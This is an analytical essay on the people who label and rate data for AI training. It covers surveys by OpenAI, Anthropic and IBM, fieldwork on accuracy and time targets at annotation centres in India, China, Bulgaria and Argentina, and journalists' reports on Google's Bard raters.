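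Annotators who all agreed that the instructions were clear may still have understood them differently. The annotators who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, about as often as researchers on an earlier summarising project had, but some of the disagreement may come from the instructions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that an annotator whom OpenAI told to check for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs could not know whether to apply company policy, community standards or a personal sense of those words. Annotators might not have been able to articulate this problem, in which case they would have answered that the instructions were clear.

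Anthropic surveyed its reviewers for a narrower purpose, because its researchers worried that reading harmful conversations would distress them. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company paid 324 US crowd workers to provoke chatbots into harmful statements, a form of testing called red teaming. Reviewers then read a sample of 1,000 of these conversations, judged how successful each attack had been and tagged its topic. The researchers asked the reviewers how strongly the work had made them feel each of ten emotions, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"), and included a box for comments.

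The 49 responses came from a pool of 15 people. "Attentive" had the highest average, at 1.73, and "upset" had the highest of the clearly negative feelings, at 0.31. An average of 0.31 over 49 responses could mean 15 responses of 1 and the rest 0, or three responses of 4, one of 3 and the rest 0. The second pattern would be much more worrying, but the published average would be the same for both. The responses were anonymous and sporadic, so a few enthusiasts may have supplied most of them.

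Anthropic had restricted the reviewing to Upwork workers with whom its researchers had a closer relationship. It paid them at least $20 an hour, let them skip a conversation after a preview and gave them a shared chat channel with research staff. These precautions may have kept the distress scores low. The scores are weak evidence about distress among content moderators who work to quotas, or among the 307 people on Mechanical Turk who did most of the red teaming and received between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Ganguli and colleagues write that members of the red team enjoyed the work too, but give figures only for the reviewers.

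Neither company's published questions include a critical-incident question, meaning one about a particular item that went wrong. Anthropic's researchers found such problems in the data instead. Some crowd workers had repeatedly filled in one template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another, which raised their earnings per hour. Reviewers often chose the tag "Other", a sign that the list of 20 topics was incomplete. The researchers were also unsure whether the people who attacked a model with questions about bombs or drugs could judge the answers. They suggested letting crowd workers flag attacks that needed an expert to assess, which would have recorded the workers' doubts.

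### Seven annotators with a direct line and forty without

*A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025), a later study by IBM researchers, looked at the channel annotators use to ask questions. It followed two groups of annotators from May 2024 to May 2025. They built conversations for testing retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search a collection of documents and use a language model to answer from the passages they find. This work is closer to writing and correcting than to choosing between two answers.

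An annotator wrote a question and received an answer and at least three passages. She marked each passage as relevant or irrelevant, searched for better ones, and had the model answer again from the new selection. She then corrected the answer so that it was complete and matched the passages, and labelled the question, for example as answerable or not. The researchers wanted questions hard enough for the model to get something wrong.

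Seven internal annotators worked for the same company as the researchers. They could ask questions by email, chat or video call and got personal replies. The 40 external annotators worked through a professional annotation company, and the researchers could not contact them directly. These annotators could send questions to the annotation company's representative, who met the researchers weekly, took back their replies in a batch and decided how to pass them on.

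Both groups began with a pilot and made their conversations too easy. The researchers rewrote the instructions, added examples and built reminders into the software. They discussed the changes with the internal annotators in meetings and sent the external ones the new material. The table shows the averages per conversation before and after these changes.

| Measure | Pilot, external | Pilot, internal | Main task, external | Main task, internal |
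|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations examined | 33 | 53 | 491 | 127 |
| Turns (a question and its answer) | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Turns with an edited answer | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Searches for passages | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 12.7 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The annotation company's own checkers rejected 309 of the 800 external conversations, leaving 491. The internal annotators then reviewed conversations from both groups and accepted 87% of the internal ones and 69% of the external ones. They also accepted 72% of a set that a language model had generated, although those conversations drew on fewer passages.

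In February 2025 the researchers surveyed their internal and external annotators. All seven internal annotators replied, as did 24 of the 40 external ones. The internal annotators all described the steps of the task in the intended order, but three of the ten external annotators who had made more than 100 conversations did not. Two internal annotators complained about the amount of reading, and one said there was "way too much reading and re-reading". None of the external annotators complained about this. They may have read less, as their answers suggest, or been more careful about complaining.

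### How far the comparison holds

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that a closer feedback loop produces better conversations. They acknowledge that this was not a controlled experiment, and the groups differed in several ways that could also explain the result.

The most obvious difference between internal and external annotators was pay. The company paid internal annotators by the hour and external annotators only for accepted conversations. An external annotator who added four more turns to an already acceptable conversation probably earned nothing for them. External annotators were also unpaid while they waited for replies to their questions, and with weekly batches the wait could be long.

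The later gap between the two groups could still come from pay, even though they did about equally well in the pilot. During the pilot, neither group knew yet that the researchers wanted harder conversations, and payment per conversation penalises extra effort only once a task requires it.

The gap is also smaller than it looks, because much of it comes from the internal group's longer conversations. Per turn, the internal group averaged 1.7 searches and 2.3 different passages, and the external group 1.5 and 1.7. Internal annotators averaged 60 to 75 minutes per conversation and external ones 30 to 45, but their conversations ran 7.6 and 4.2 turns, so both groups spent roughly 7 to 11 minutes on each turn. Rosenthal and colleagues read the external annotators' shorter times per conversation as a sign of less care. The times are rough and may not come from the same batch of work, so the most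 we can say is that they don't show external annotators rushing.

The groups' backgrounds differed too. Five of the seven internal annotators had at least five years' experience, compared with four of the 24 external annotators who answered the survey. Six of the internal annotators were over 60, compared with none of the external respondents. The other 16 external annotators didn't reply, so the survey could easily have missed people who had lost patience with the task.

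The acceptance rates could be biased in either direction. Internal annotators were judging their own group's work against strangers' work, and Rosenthal and colleagues accept that these annotators may have favoured their own group. Of the external conversations they rejected, 74% had already triggered at least one automatic warning, for example about too few edits, but so had 60% of the conversations they accepted, so the warnings support their decisions less than the 74% figure suggests. The annotation company had also already removed the weakest external conversations, so the gap before any checking could have been wider than 87% to 69%.

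The study cannot show how much of the difference in quality came from direct access to the researchers. A fairer test would give that access to a randomly chosen half of the external annotators and leave everyone's pay unchanged.

The study provides good evidence about which problems reached the researchers. Internal annotators told them where the instructions were confusing, for instance about keeping the passages varied across a whole conversation. Many of the faults in the external annotators' early conversations involved the same problems. Yet the researchers never received any feedback on the training material from external annotators. The external annotators may not have sent any, or the representative may have dealt with it. The researchers used the internal annotators' comments to rewrite the guidelines and videos for everyone.

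A small group of annotators who can talk directly to the developers can therefore find faults that affect a much larger group, but not faults that only the larger group has. The survey showed that some experienced external annotators described the steps in the wrong order. Discussion with the internal annotators would not have revealed this, because none of them made that mistake.

Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that reminders in the software can replace some of the missing contact, but their own figures give this little support. They asked annotators to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much the quality of their conversations would suffer without the reminders. Internal annotators averaged 4.29, while external annotators, who most needed a substitute for direct contact, averaged 2.88.

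### From a question to a new rule

In the ibuprofen example, "more accurate" could mean making more correct claims or containing no dangerous error. The example shows what has to happen before an annotator's report changes the guidelines.

To report an unclear instruction, an annotator first has to decide that the fault lies in the instruction and not in her, then spend time that a platform paying by the item may not pay for. Skipping the item is often easier. OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators to skip requests that were very unclear, which kept guesses out of the data, but a skipped item doesn't show what was unclear about it.

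Her question next goes to a team leader at the intermediary. It may be sensible for the team leader to answer it, since the client doesn't need to hear the same question from forty people. But if the team leader has a delivery target to meet and tells her to count the correct claims, the whole team may end up following a rule that the client never wrote and doesn't know about.

If the question reaches the client, someone there has to find out whether it concerns one odd item or a gap in the guidelines. They can check whether annotators disagreed in the same way on other medical questions. If they did, the client can decide that a dangerous error outweighs any number of correct claims, add the rule with an example, and send it to every team. The intermediary can cause problems again here by passing the new rule on late or only to the person who asked.

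Judgements made before the change remain in the data. Unless the client redoes or discards the ones that the new rule affects, the reward model will learn from both versions of the rule.

Meta has described how it handled such questions for *SAM 3* (2025), an image model whose annotators worked for an outside vendor. The research team met the vendor weekly, answered its questions about ambiguous cases in a shared spreadsheet and frequently added new cases to the guidelines. This is a good way to keep answers from getting lost. But the questions came from the vendor, so an annotator's doubt presumably reached the spreadsheet only if the vendor chose to write it down.

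The route is longer in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese preference data with 29 professional annotators. Two of them judge each item independently, and if they differ, they discuss it until they agree, relying on the guidelines rather than their personal judgement. Serious disagreements that they cannot settle go to the data delivery team, then to data operations, and finally to the algorithm's developers. Because only disagreement starts this process, it doesn't catch mistakes that both annotators make. If both counted correct claims, for example, they would both choose the dangerous ibuprofen answer, and nobody further up would see a problem.

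Researchers can also find faults in an annotation task by doing it themselves. *MENLO* (2025), which collected ratings of model answers in 47 languages, began with a pilot in five languages that the researchers spoke. They struggled to agree on whether an answer's tone suited the local culture, so they revised the prompts, guidelines and software. Before the changes, 75% of pairs of ratings for this quality were within one point of each other on a five-point scale. Afterwards, 84% were, though the figure for Italian fell from 79% to 71%. Because they changed several things at once, the overall improvement doesn't show how much the new guidelines contributed.

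Rising agreement is also weak evidence that a rule is right. A client could get high agreement on the ibuprofen item by telling every annotator to choose the longer answer, even if that answer were worse.

Coyne argues that when an annotator and a client disagree about a rule, the annotator's role determines who should give way. If annotators are there to apply the designers' preferences to new cases, the client can overrule them freely. If the client wants evidence about something outside the company, such as whether a drug combination is safe, it has reason to take a former nurse's objection seriously even when the objection conflicts with the guidelines. Coyne describes a third possibility, in which a representative group of annotators has some authority to decide how the system should behave.

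An open channel between annotators and researchers is less clearly good than the IBM study suggests, because the researchers' answers also teach annotators what the researchers think. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that InstructGPT was learning its designers' preferences, partly because they settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. Coyne criticises an Anthropic project for discussing hard cases on Slack when it otherwise relied on annotators' independent judgement, but allows that this may have been necessary in practice. A client that wants both clear rules and independent views could record the annotator's judgement before answering her question.

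### Access and dependence

The strongest argument for developers questioning their own annotators is that developers can compare what annotators report with what they did. In the IBM survey, external annotators rated the importance of the search tool for extra passages at 3.79 out of 5 on average, while internal annotators rated it at 4.57. The external annotators' conversations also contained fewer passages. An outside interviewer could have collected the opinions but probably not the conversations. Developers can also correct the guidelines within days, while an outside researcher has to persuade someone at the company first.

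Because the annotators depended on the developer, their favourable answers deserve less trust than their critical ones. OpenAI chose its training annotators partly for how often they agreed with its researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75%, so people who saw the task very differently were less likely to be in the survey. The survey was anonymous, but OpenAI sent it together with one on demographics. The published percentages suggest that seven nationalities had only one respondent each. The only Uruguayan in a team of about 40 might well have doubted that a complaint about pay would stay anonymous.

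One of the reviewer comments that Anthropic quotes is "Happy to do more of these". The reviewer may have meant it, but freelancers also write this to clients when they hope for more work, and a client can't tell from its own survey which was the reason.

Annotators' complaints to whoever pays them deserve more weight, because complaining is risky and brings the annotator little. Reporting a confusing instruction is less risky than complaining about pay or a supervisor, and a developer can reduce the risk further by asking about individual items. The expert reviews in *APTER* work this way, since an expert can report that a rubric was flawed without criticising an employer. Developers are therefore well placed to learn what is wrong with their guidelines, but badly placed to learn that annotators guess because the pay is too low or that a team leader discourages questions. A satisfaction survey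 with no complaints is not good evidence that these things don't happen.

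## Researchers observing annotation companies in India and China

Since 2019, academic teams have observed annotators at work in a handful of annotation companies, most of which labelled images, video or sound.

Their fieldwork is relevant to a dispute about what causes labelling errors. Some attribute the errors to annotators' own prejudices, habits and blind spots. Others attribute them to clients and managers, who impose categories and targets that don't fit the data, which annotators apply because their income depends on it. A client that blames individual bias can recruit a more varied group, collect several judgements on each item and discard the outliers. None of this helps if the instructions are wrong, because everyone who follows them makes the same mistake. But identical mistakes don't prove that the instructions are wrong, since annotators from the same town may also share a prejudice.

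### Three image projects in Sofia and Buenos Aires

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, argued that earlier research had concentrated on annotators' bias and neglected the people who give annotators orders. In the summer of 2019 they spent several weeks at two companies that labelled images. The Buenos Aires company had about 200 salaried data workers, who earned the legal minimum of 1.70 dollars an hour. The company in Sofia had about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture. The 24 interviews also included some with managers of annotation companies in Iraq, Kenya and India, and with staff at a Berlin firm that uses labelled images in its own product.

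In one Sofia project, annotators labelled faces in what looked like private phone pictures. The client's email told them to draw a box around each face and choose a sex, an age group and one of seven ethnic labels: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or Afroamerican. The researcher wondered how anyone could tell from a photo whether a woman was over 65. The question surprised Ali, an annotator who also managed the project. He zoomed in on the skin around a woman's eyes, where the researcher could barely make out wrinkles, and said, "Everything is clear!" None of the annotators had asked him anything about the task.

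Both kinds of error are possible here. Whether a woman looks 64 or 66 depends on the annotator's judgment. But the client supplied the list of ethnic labels, which had no obvious option for people from the Middle East, including most of the company's own workers. Even an impartial annotator would have had to pick one of the seven. Miceli and colleagues did not compare the labels with the real ages or backgrounds of the people in the pictures, so their study doesn't show how many errors came from each source.

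In a second Sofia project, annotators outlined damage on photographs of cars. When their outlines differed, the company called them in for "alignment meetings". Eva, its founder, described the aim as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Some standardisation is necessary, because the client can't do much with the data if one annotator outlines a scratch and another outlines the whole door.

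The Buenos Aires project is the most revealing because the client gave hardly any instructions. The client, a large local company trying out several annotation firms, asked for counts of the vehicles entering a petrol station, in categories that the annotators were to invent. The team began with five categories, added more, and argued over whether an SUV was a car. Although they were free to choose the categories, they still tried to work out what the client would want. Nati, a quality analyst, explained: "We try to guess what the client would value the most".

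This supports the claim that hierarchy shapes labels, but it doesn't show that the labels were wrong. Whether an SUV should be labeled a car depends on what the labels are for, and only the client knew that. The team was also competing for a contract, so it had an unusually strong reason to please the client.

A reviewer called Elisabeth described a clearer case of deference. On an earlier project she had been sure of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and she concluded that she had been "wrong all along". Miceli and colleagues call this naturalisation, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for coming to see an imposed classification as simply how things are. Elisabeth may have been wrong, but by her own account the client's authority convinced her. At both companies, annotators usually resolved doubts by asking a superior rather than discussing them with one another.

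Threats can produce the same deference. In *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022), Miceli and Posada quote instructions that ask for "accurate responses" and warn that workers who don't provide them will lose access to the job. They point out that "accurate" means whatever the client believes to be true. Another of their examples is "We value your individual opinion and review each result". An annotator who reads that would be sensible to give the opinion she expects the reviewer to accept.

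Fieldwork can show that annotators defer, but measuring how much the instructions matter requires changing them and comparing the labels. *AAPOR short course 2026* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, presents such a comparison for text, in which five designs of a labelling task produced different shares of "offensive" and "hateful" labels. A client can therefore change its data by redesigning the task, without changing anyone's opinions. Annotators' own bias could also affect the labels, since people could still disagree within each design.

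### The numbers at two Indian centres

Numerical targets are another kind of instruction. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) examines how they work at two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns. Both centres belonged to a network of six affiliated with a Bangalore company that the paper calls Data Futures, which won contracts from AI developers and passed the work on. Most annotators were recent graduates in their twenties from the surrounding area, and more than half of the staff were women.

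Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours observing over four week-long visits between June and August 2022. She grew up in the region, speaks the languages used at both centres and had done annotation work for earlier research. She sat beside annotators while they worked, attended training sessions and team meetings, and talked to people over lunch and on the bus. In all, she spoke with 30 annotators, eight team leaders and seven managers. She also held nine longer interviews, averaging 70 minutes, with managers and senior team leaders who had been with the organisation for at least five years.

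Some annotators verified road signs for a mapping system, and others outlined buildings or decided whether two products in online shops were the same. At one centre, nearly 100 people supported shops without tills, where cameras and sensors track what customers pick up. When the system's confidence was low, an annotator in India watched the video and corrected the bill, and the corrections also became training data.

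Managers in all these projects relied on counts. The table shows the main ones that applied to individual annotators.

| Count | How the centres produced it | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly output | Annotators entered the number of finished tasks in a shared spreadsheet every hour | How difficult the tasks were |
| Average handling time | Staff worked out the average time per task each day and marked it red if it exceeded an agreed baseline | The effect of repeating one task for weeks |
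| Accuracy | If a checker changed an annotator's answer, the original answer counted as an error | Whether the item had a clear answer |
| Goodwill | Managers turned questions about compliance, helpfulness and time off into a number | The reasons for someone's behaviour |

The centres combined these counts with attendance records into a performance score from 1 to 4.

The counts were useful because a sudden drop in hourly output could reveal that the annotation software had slowed down or that someone had a question. But they were also used to control small parts of the day. One team leader typically announced that everyone had to complete at least 25 items an hour, and that only those who had done so could leave for lunch.

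Managers themselves expected the targets to cause mistakes. Das, a junior team leader on the product-matching project, said that if someone had matched only 30 or 40 of the day's target of 250 products by midday, he expected more errors in the afternoon. He could see from the spreadsheet whose work to watch, but it did not prompt him to ask whether 250 was a reasonable target for that day's products, and he probably couldn't change it.

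### Two occasions when the count won

An annotator whom the paper calls Teju had to decide whether two products matched, but she couldn't tell whether the first was a film or a video game. The description resembled those of games she had seen, but the product could have been a film about a game or a game based on a popular film. She asked her colleagues, who took turns reading both descriptions, but none of them was sure. One of them, Ram, told her to skip it, saying that managers would call a meeting and lecture the team if its accuracy dropped.

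Teju had correctly judged that the item was ambiguous, which the client needed to know. But the software offered her a "Skip Task" button, and a wrong guess would have counted against her. Suppose she faces 100 pairs of products, of which 90 are clear and ten are ambiguous. If she answers them all and the checker overturns five of her answers on the ambiguous pairs, her accuracy is 95%. If she skips those ten, she gets 90 out of 90, or 100%. Her score rises by five points, although her judgement is no better and the client loses its labels for the ten hardest pairs.

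Skipping isn't always harmful, since a client could study the skipped items to learn which cases its rules don't cover. But Ram's advice wasn't meant to inform the client. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe this episode in detail but don't estimate how often annotators skipped items to protect their scores. A client could check its own records to see whether annotators skip more when their accuracy is close to the limit.

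The second case concerns hourly targets. Before starting a new type of task, annotators worked on a sample for about an hour, and the average number of items they completed became the proposed target. The centres called this benchmarking. On a pilot mapping project, the team found that 50 items an hour was realistic, but the client, which had tried some samples itself, wanted 60 to 70.

An annotator has 72 seconds for each item at 50 items an hour, and about 51 seconds at 70. The client may have been acting in good faith, because people do get faster with practice. On another project, a client argued that annotators could now do more than 100 items an hour because the task had changed a little. The annotators were normally the first people to work through a new dataset, but the client could reject the estimate they based on that work, and production could not start until the client agreed.

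Even 50 may have been too high. Kantha, a senior manager at Data Futures' headquarters, said that clients ignore how tiring it is to do the same task every day, and that nobody can keep up the pace of a single hour indefinitely. A benchmark taken in the first hour measures people when they are fresh but haven't yet improved with practice, so it could be too high or too low. Measuring again after three weeks would be an easy way to find out, but the centres had little incentive to argue, since the managers who resisted high targets were also asking the same clients for more work.

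That commercial interest also affected how the centres used their accuracy figures. One centre checked every till-less shopping task at its own expense and reported that 99.5% met its standard. Balaji, a manager there, said the client was not very focused on quality at the time, and the centre had used the results to propose that the client pay for dedicated checkers. The 99.5% is weak evidence of accuracy because the centre set the standard, did the checking and hoped to sell more of it, though the work may well have been excellent.

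### What "regime of counting" means

Chandhiramowuli and colleagues call this arrangement a regime of counting, a term they take from Bowker and Star's work on classification in American politics. In such a regime, people run things as though everything that matters can be counted. Whoever chooses what to count then has a great deal of control over the work, and what nobody counts tends to go unrewarded.

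Help between colleagues is the best example. Annotators often turned their monitors towards a neighbour to ask whether a blurry bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. In one video, an adult entered a shop with three children, who raced around grabbing products while the adult put many of them back. Three or four annotators each followed one child, then worked out together what the family had taken. This was probably the only practical way to check the bill. But the system matched every answer to a single annotator, so it could not record that several people had produced this one. The goodwill score might have rewarded their helpfulness in general, but the client couldn't learn from it that some items need three people.

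Any centre with 1,500 people on one client's projects, as one of these had, needs to know how much work it has finished, so counting is not itself at fault. Counts do harm when a person's treatment depends on them but that person's real task is harder to measure. The same accuracy figure would do less damage if a low score led to a conversation about the items instead of a lecture.

### How a Chinese centre reaches 98 or 99 per cent

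Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used nine months of fieldwork at several sites in China to study what happens when the client specifies the accuracy rate, in *The Making of Performative Accuracy in AI Training*. *Conceptualizing Precision Labor in Artificial Intelligence Training* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same research, describes how Zhang worked as an intern in an annotation centre for nine weeks. Zhang took part in projects and team meetings, attended certificate courses and conducted 16 formal interviews. An intern who has to meet the accuracy target learns things about it that a visitor might not, such as what it's like to have the same work sent back twice.

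Projects there typically required overall accuracy above 95%. Zimo, who had worked as both annotator and reviewer, said that accuracy "means meeting clients' requirements", which were 98% for some clients and 99% for others. The way accuracy was measured varied by type of project, but workers mostly experienced it as a single production goal.

A reviewer checked each annotator's work and returned it if there were too many errors. A quality inspector then checked it again, followed by inspectors appointed by the client, who sometimes also tested it with algorithms. If the work failed at any stage, it went back for correction or the project counted as a failure. Each round probably removed some genuine mistakes, such as a forgotten label, but it also showed annotators which answers the people above them would accept.

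A simple example shows why a target can force that kind of learning. Suppose a project has 1,000 sound clips. The words are clear in 950 of them, and the annotator and reviewer always agree on those. The other 50 have two equally reasonable interpretations, and each person picks one independently, so they agree on about half. That gives about 975 matches, or 97.5%. A 98% target requires about five more matches, and a 99% target about 15 more. Listening more carefully won't help, because the disputed clips have no single right answer. Annotators can close the gap only by learning which interpretation the reviewer prefers, persuading the reviewer to accept theirs, or getting rid of the difficult clips.

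This helps to explain the phrase "performative accuracy". People produce the accuracy figure through training, checking and rework, and then present it as a property of the data. The phrase doesn't imply fraud, since a dataset can legitimately score 99% on the client's test while 50 of its 1,000 labels reflect a reviewer's habits. A user of the data couldn't tell these labels from the rest, so high agreement alone is weak evidence of quality.

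Zhang and colleagues use the term "precision labour" for the effort behind such figures, the hidden work of removing ambiguity so that the technology looks objective. They found that it harmed workers' health and finances. When workers missed the standard, companies deducted their pay, suspended them or made them attend unpaid retraining. Workers had to suppress their frustration and adapt their thinking to what the checks required. They faced factory-style discipline and the kinds of games and scores that delivery apps use, without the social protection of a factory job or the flexibility of app work.

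These findings establish that such penalties exist, because a few consistent accounts and some time on the job are enough to show that. They don't establish how common the penalties are in China or how much illness they cause, which would require comparing similar centres with different accuracy targets.

The researchers also found that workers in these Chinese centres often changed their decisions to match a machine's output, which they treated as a likely guide to the right answer. Clients pay annotators partly to catch a model's mistakes, but if disagreeing with the model looks like an error, annotators may copy those mistakes into the next round of training data. Annotators in Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara's experiment also tended to adopt a language model's suggestions, but the workers in China could lose pay for an answer that failed the check.

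### Judgement that a questionnaire would miss

Ali would presumably have agreed on a questionnaire that the instructions for the face project were clear, as OpenAI's annotators did about theirs. But the researcher asked him to show how he judged age, and saw that he relied on his own reading of faint lines around the eyes, which no instruction mentioned. He also gave the lower age limit for "woman" as 15, whereas the client's email set it at 16. He may have misspoken in a foreign language, but a questionnaire that only asked whether the instructions were clear wouldn't have revealed the discrepancy.

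Miceli and colleagues came across this approach partly by accident. Many annotators in Sofia spoke too little English to give long answers, so the researchers asked them to demonstrate the work on screen. Some people also misunderstood questions about bias or had never heard of the idea. In Buenos Aires, the annotators the researchers interviewed didn't connect the terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" with their own jobs, so their survey answers to "Does your work make AI biased?" would have been almost meaningless.

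Research with disabled annotators in China gives the best example of a skill that goes unnamed. The anthropologist Wu (2024) did 14 months of fieldwork over three years for *Autonomy Work*. Wu's earlier article, *Good for tech*, is about people who annotated data for smart home systems, where both the data and the rules were often unclear. Wu argues that this work needs a stable team whose members keep adjusting their interpretations to match each other's, and that the disabled workers' trained judgement gave the systems a technical advantage.

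Semafor's *The hidden army of workers in China influencing how AI is built* reports that several annotators who worked on audio clips told Wu they often heard something different from what the quality reviewers heard. To get their work approved, they learned to hear the clips as the reviewers did. "There is no standard", one of them, Wenbo, said. Yet their work had to meet some unwritten standard to pass. The annotators could say that they adjusted to the reviewers, but they would find it much harder to describe what they now listened for.

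The example also complicates the distinction between annotator bias and imposed instructions. The annotators first relied on their own perception of the clips. The reviewer then imposed a preference that no rule required, so it could have been the reviewer's personal bias. One person's bias can therefore enter a dataset through the labels of everyone who works under that person. Adding more annotators under the same reviewer wouldn't dilute it. To detect it, the client would need to give the same clips to teams with different reviewers and compare the results.

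Annotators may work more carefully, or help one another more, when a visitor is watching. Observation is also a poor way to estimate how common a behaviour is. In 160 hours, Chandhiramowuli could see that annotators regularly consulted their neighbours, but a short anonymous survey of the whole centre would better estimate how many of them skip items to protect their accuracy.

### Who let the researchers in

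Managers approved the fieldwork at the companies in Buenos Aires, Sofia and India. Miceli and colleagues signed non-disclosure agreements, and one client asked them not to publish the exact labels for car damage. The founder of the Sofia company proposed whom they would interview. The Indian study began as a partnership with Data Futures, which wanted to learn about good practice at its own centres. Chandhiramowuli signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, and senior managers helped choose the five projects she would follow. The team later shared its findings with them. Miceli's later work, in which data workers do the research themselves, depends less on managers' permission.

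Companies with something to hide are less likely to admit researchers, so conditions elsewhere may be worse than at these centres. Access may also have influenced whom the studies blame. At the Indian centres, managers and senior team leaders gave all nine of the longer interviews, and it suited them to say that unreasonable targets came from clients. They may be right. The account of the benchmarking dispute is plausible, but a senior team leader is the source for how 50 became 60 or 70, and no client gives its side. Teju's skipped item is firmer evidence, because Chandhiramowuli saw it happen and it also reflects badly on the centre's own management.

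Chandhiramowuli did the research while at Google Research, where her co-author Ding Wang worked. Google buys annotation on a large scale, so it has an interest in how researchers describe clients. The paper is sharply critical of clients' power over annotators, so the connection probably didn't soften its main conclusion. But it could have affected what annotators were willing to tell her, if they knew of it and wondered whether Google might become a customer. The paper doesn't name the centres' clients.

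The studies also cover only a small number of sites. According to *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025), Chinese and American developers largely rely on separate annotation industries, so it is notable that researchers found annotators adjusting to a client's or reviewer's expectations in Argentina, Bulgaria and China, and managing their accuracy scores in India. But the studies are not fully independent. Tianling Yang worked on both the 2019 fieldwork and the Chinese study, Miceli co-wrote the 2025 paper, and the Indian team built on Miceli's earlier results. Researchers who expect to find power at work in labelling will notice it more readily. Miceli and colleagues say they chose companies with clear hierarchies and expected tensions over power to be more prominent among vulnerable workers.

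### What should carry over to human feedback

Few of the people in these studies compared chatbot answers, but their industry overlaps with human feedback work. Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine based in Shanghai, describes Chinese annotators who also score conversations and mark which responses fit human values. In *Inside the data factory*, the US data company Labelbox explains how it measures quality, including the quality of ratings that AI trainers give. It calculates how far the trainers agree and how widely their scores spread, and treats a narrow spread as a sign of higher precision. Labelbox therefore assesses opinions with much the same kind of number that managers used for road signs.

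The finding most likely to carry over is that annotators learn to predict the reviewer's answer when an overturned answer counts as an error. The conditions that encourage this are, if anything, stronger in preference comparisons. A sharper image could prove a reviewer wrong about whether a bottle in a video is Coke or Dr Pepper, but often nothing comparable can show which of two essays is better, so the annotator has less ground for an appeal. For Nvidia's *HelpSteer2* data, Scale AI removed the work of annotators who kept disagreeing with others. This may have caught careless annotators, but it would also have given careful ones a reason to choose what they thought the majority would choose.

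The problems with time targets should carry over to human feedback wherever a timer or payment per item gives annotators a reason to hurry. They may be worse there, because some comparisons take much longer than others. Choosing between two jokes takes seconds, while checking a claim about drug interactions takes minutes. A target based on the average allows too much time for the jokes and too little for the medical claim, where a mistake matters more.

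The findings on skipping apply to human feedback only if the task allows skipping and penalizes it less than a wrong answer. Under OpenAI's rule on skipping unclear requests and Nvidia's rule on dropping comparisons declared invalid, an annotator worried about her score could avoid difficult items. If many did so, the reward model would be trained on fewer of the questions where it most needs human feedback.

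The Indian annotators' habit of helping one another is less likely to carry over. People who work from home for a platform have no colleague beside them to ask, and clients that want independent judgements forbid consultation. Working alone preserves the variety of opinions, but annotators who don't recognise a product or a medical term have to guess. Hourly counts matter less for experts who spend many hours on one task, although reviewers can still send their work back.

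A client could test the most important of these predictions without fieldwork. It could tell a randomly chosen half of its annotators that disagreeing with reviewers will no longer affect their pay or future work, and leave the rules unchanged for the other half. Both groups would judge the same comparisons, some clear and some disputed. If annotators have been guessing what reviewers want, the first group's choices should vary more on the disputed items but hardly change on the clear ones. If they vary more on the clear items too, the penalty was also keeping annotators careful, and the client would have a reason to keep some form of it.

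## Journalists' interviews with annotators for Google, OpenAI and Meta

Journalists can interview annotators without the company's permission. They find annotators through unions, social networks and earlier contacts, and some annotators share guidelines, payslips or recordings of meetings. Several of the reports are about people who rated and rewrote chatbot answers, while most of the fieldwork in India and China was about work on images, video and sound. Annotators take a bigger risk when they talk to a reporter than when they talk to a researcher their manager has approved, and many of these sources asked to stay anonymous.

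### Google's rules for rating Bard

In July 2023 the news agency Bloomberg reported on the people who rated answers from Bard, the Google chatbot now called Gemini. For *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) interviewed six people who worked on Google contracts for outside companies, including Appen and the consultancy Accenture. The article also quoted from guidelines that Bloomberg had obtained.

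The annotators said they had to assess answers on subjects in which they had no expertise, from medication doses to state laws. According to the documents, the time limit could be as short as three minutes. The annotators didn't know which system had written an answer or what happened to their ratings. One answer began with a phrase about a "knowledge cutoff in September 2021", which people associate with OpenAI's GPT-4, and annotators wondered why that answer was in their tasks. Google said it had not trained Bard on ChatGPT data. Annotators could report problems to Google only through a comment box on each task.

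The leaked guidelines support part of this account. Google told annotators rating an answer's helpfulness to look for misleading content using their "current knowledge or quick web search", and said they did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". In one example, an answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" said his film *Moonwalker* came out in 1983 instead of 1988. Google classed this as a minor mistake in the context of the question.

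The rule makes sense for that question, because annotators need some way to weigh a small error against an otherwise good answer, and without a rule each would invent their own. The guidelines in the ibuprofen example failed because they didn't provide one. But Google's rule works only if annotators can tell which errors are small.

### A dose of lisinopril

Another example in the guidelines covers the evidence an annotator could use to determine the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure. This example may belong to a task described in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, in which annotators received a user's question, the chatbot's answer, and a few machine-written sentences with their sources. Google warned them that these sentences might often "misrepresent the information" in the source or add something that wasn't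 there.

An invented example shows how much an annotator can check in three minutes. A user asks a chatbot how much lisinopril to take. The annotator has to check one sentence of the answer, "The usual starting dose is 10 mg once a day", against a hospital's web page. The annotator finds the same figure on the page and correctly marks the sentence as supported. But further down, the page gives a starting dose of 5 mg for people who also take a diuretic, a drug that makes the body pass more water. The chatbot left that out, so its answer could harm someone even though it has a good source.

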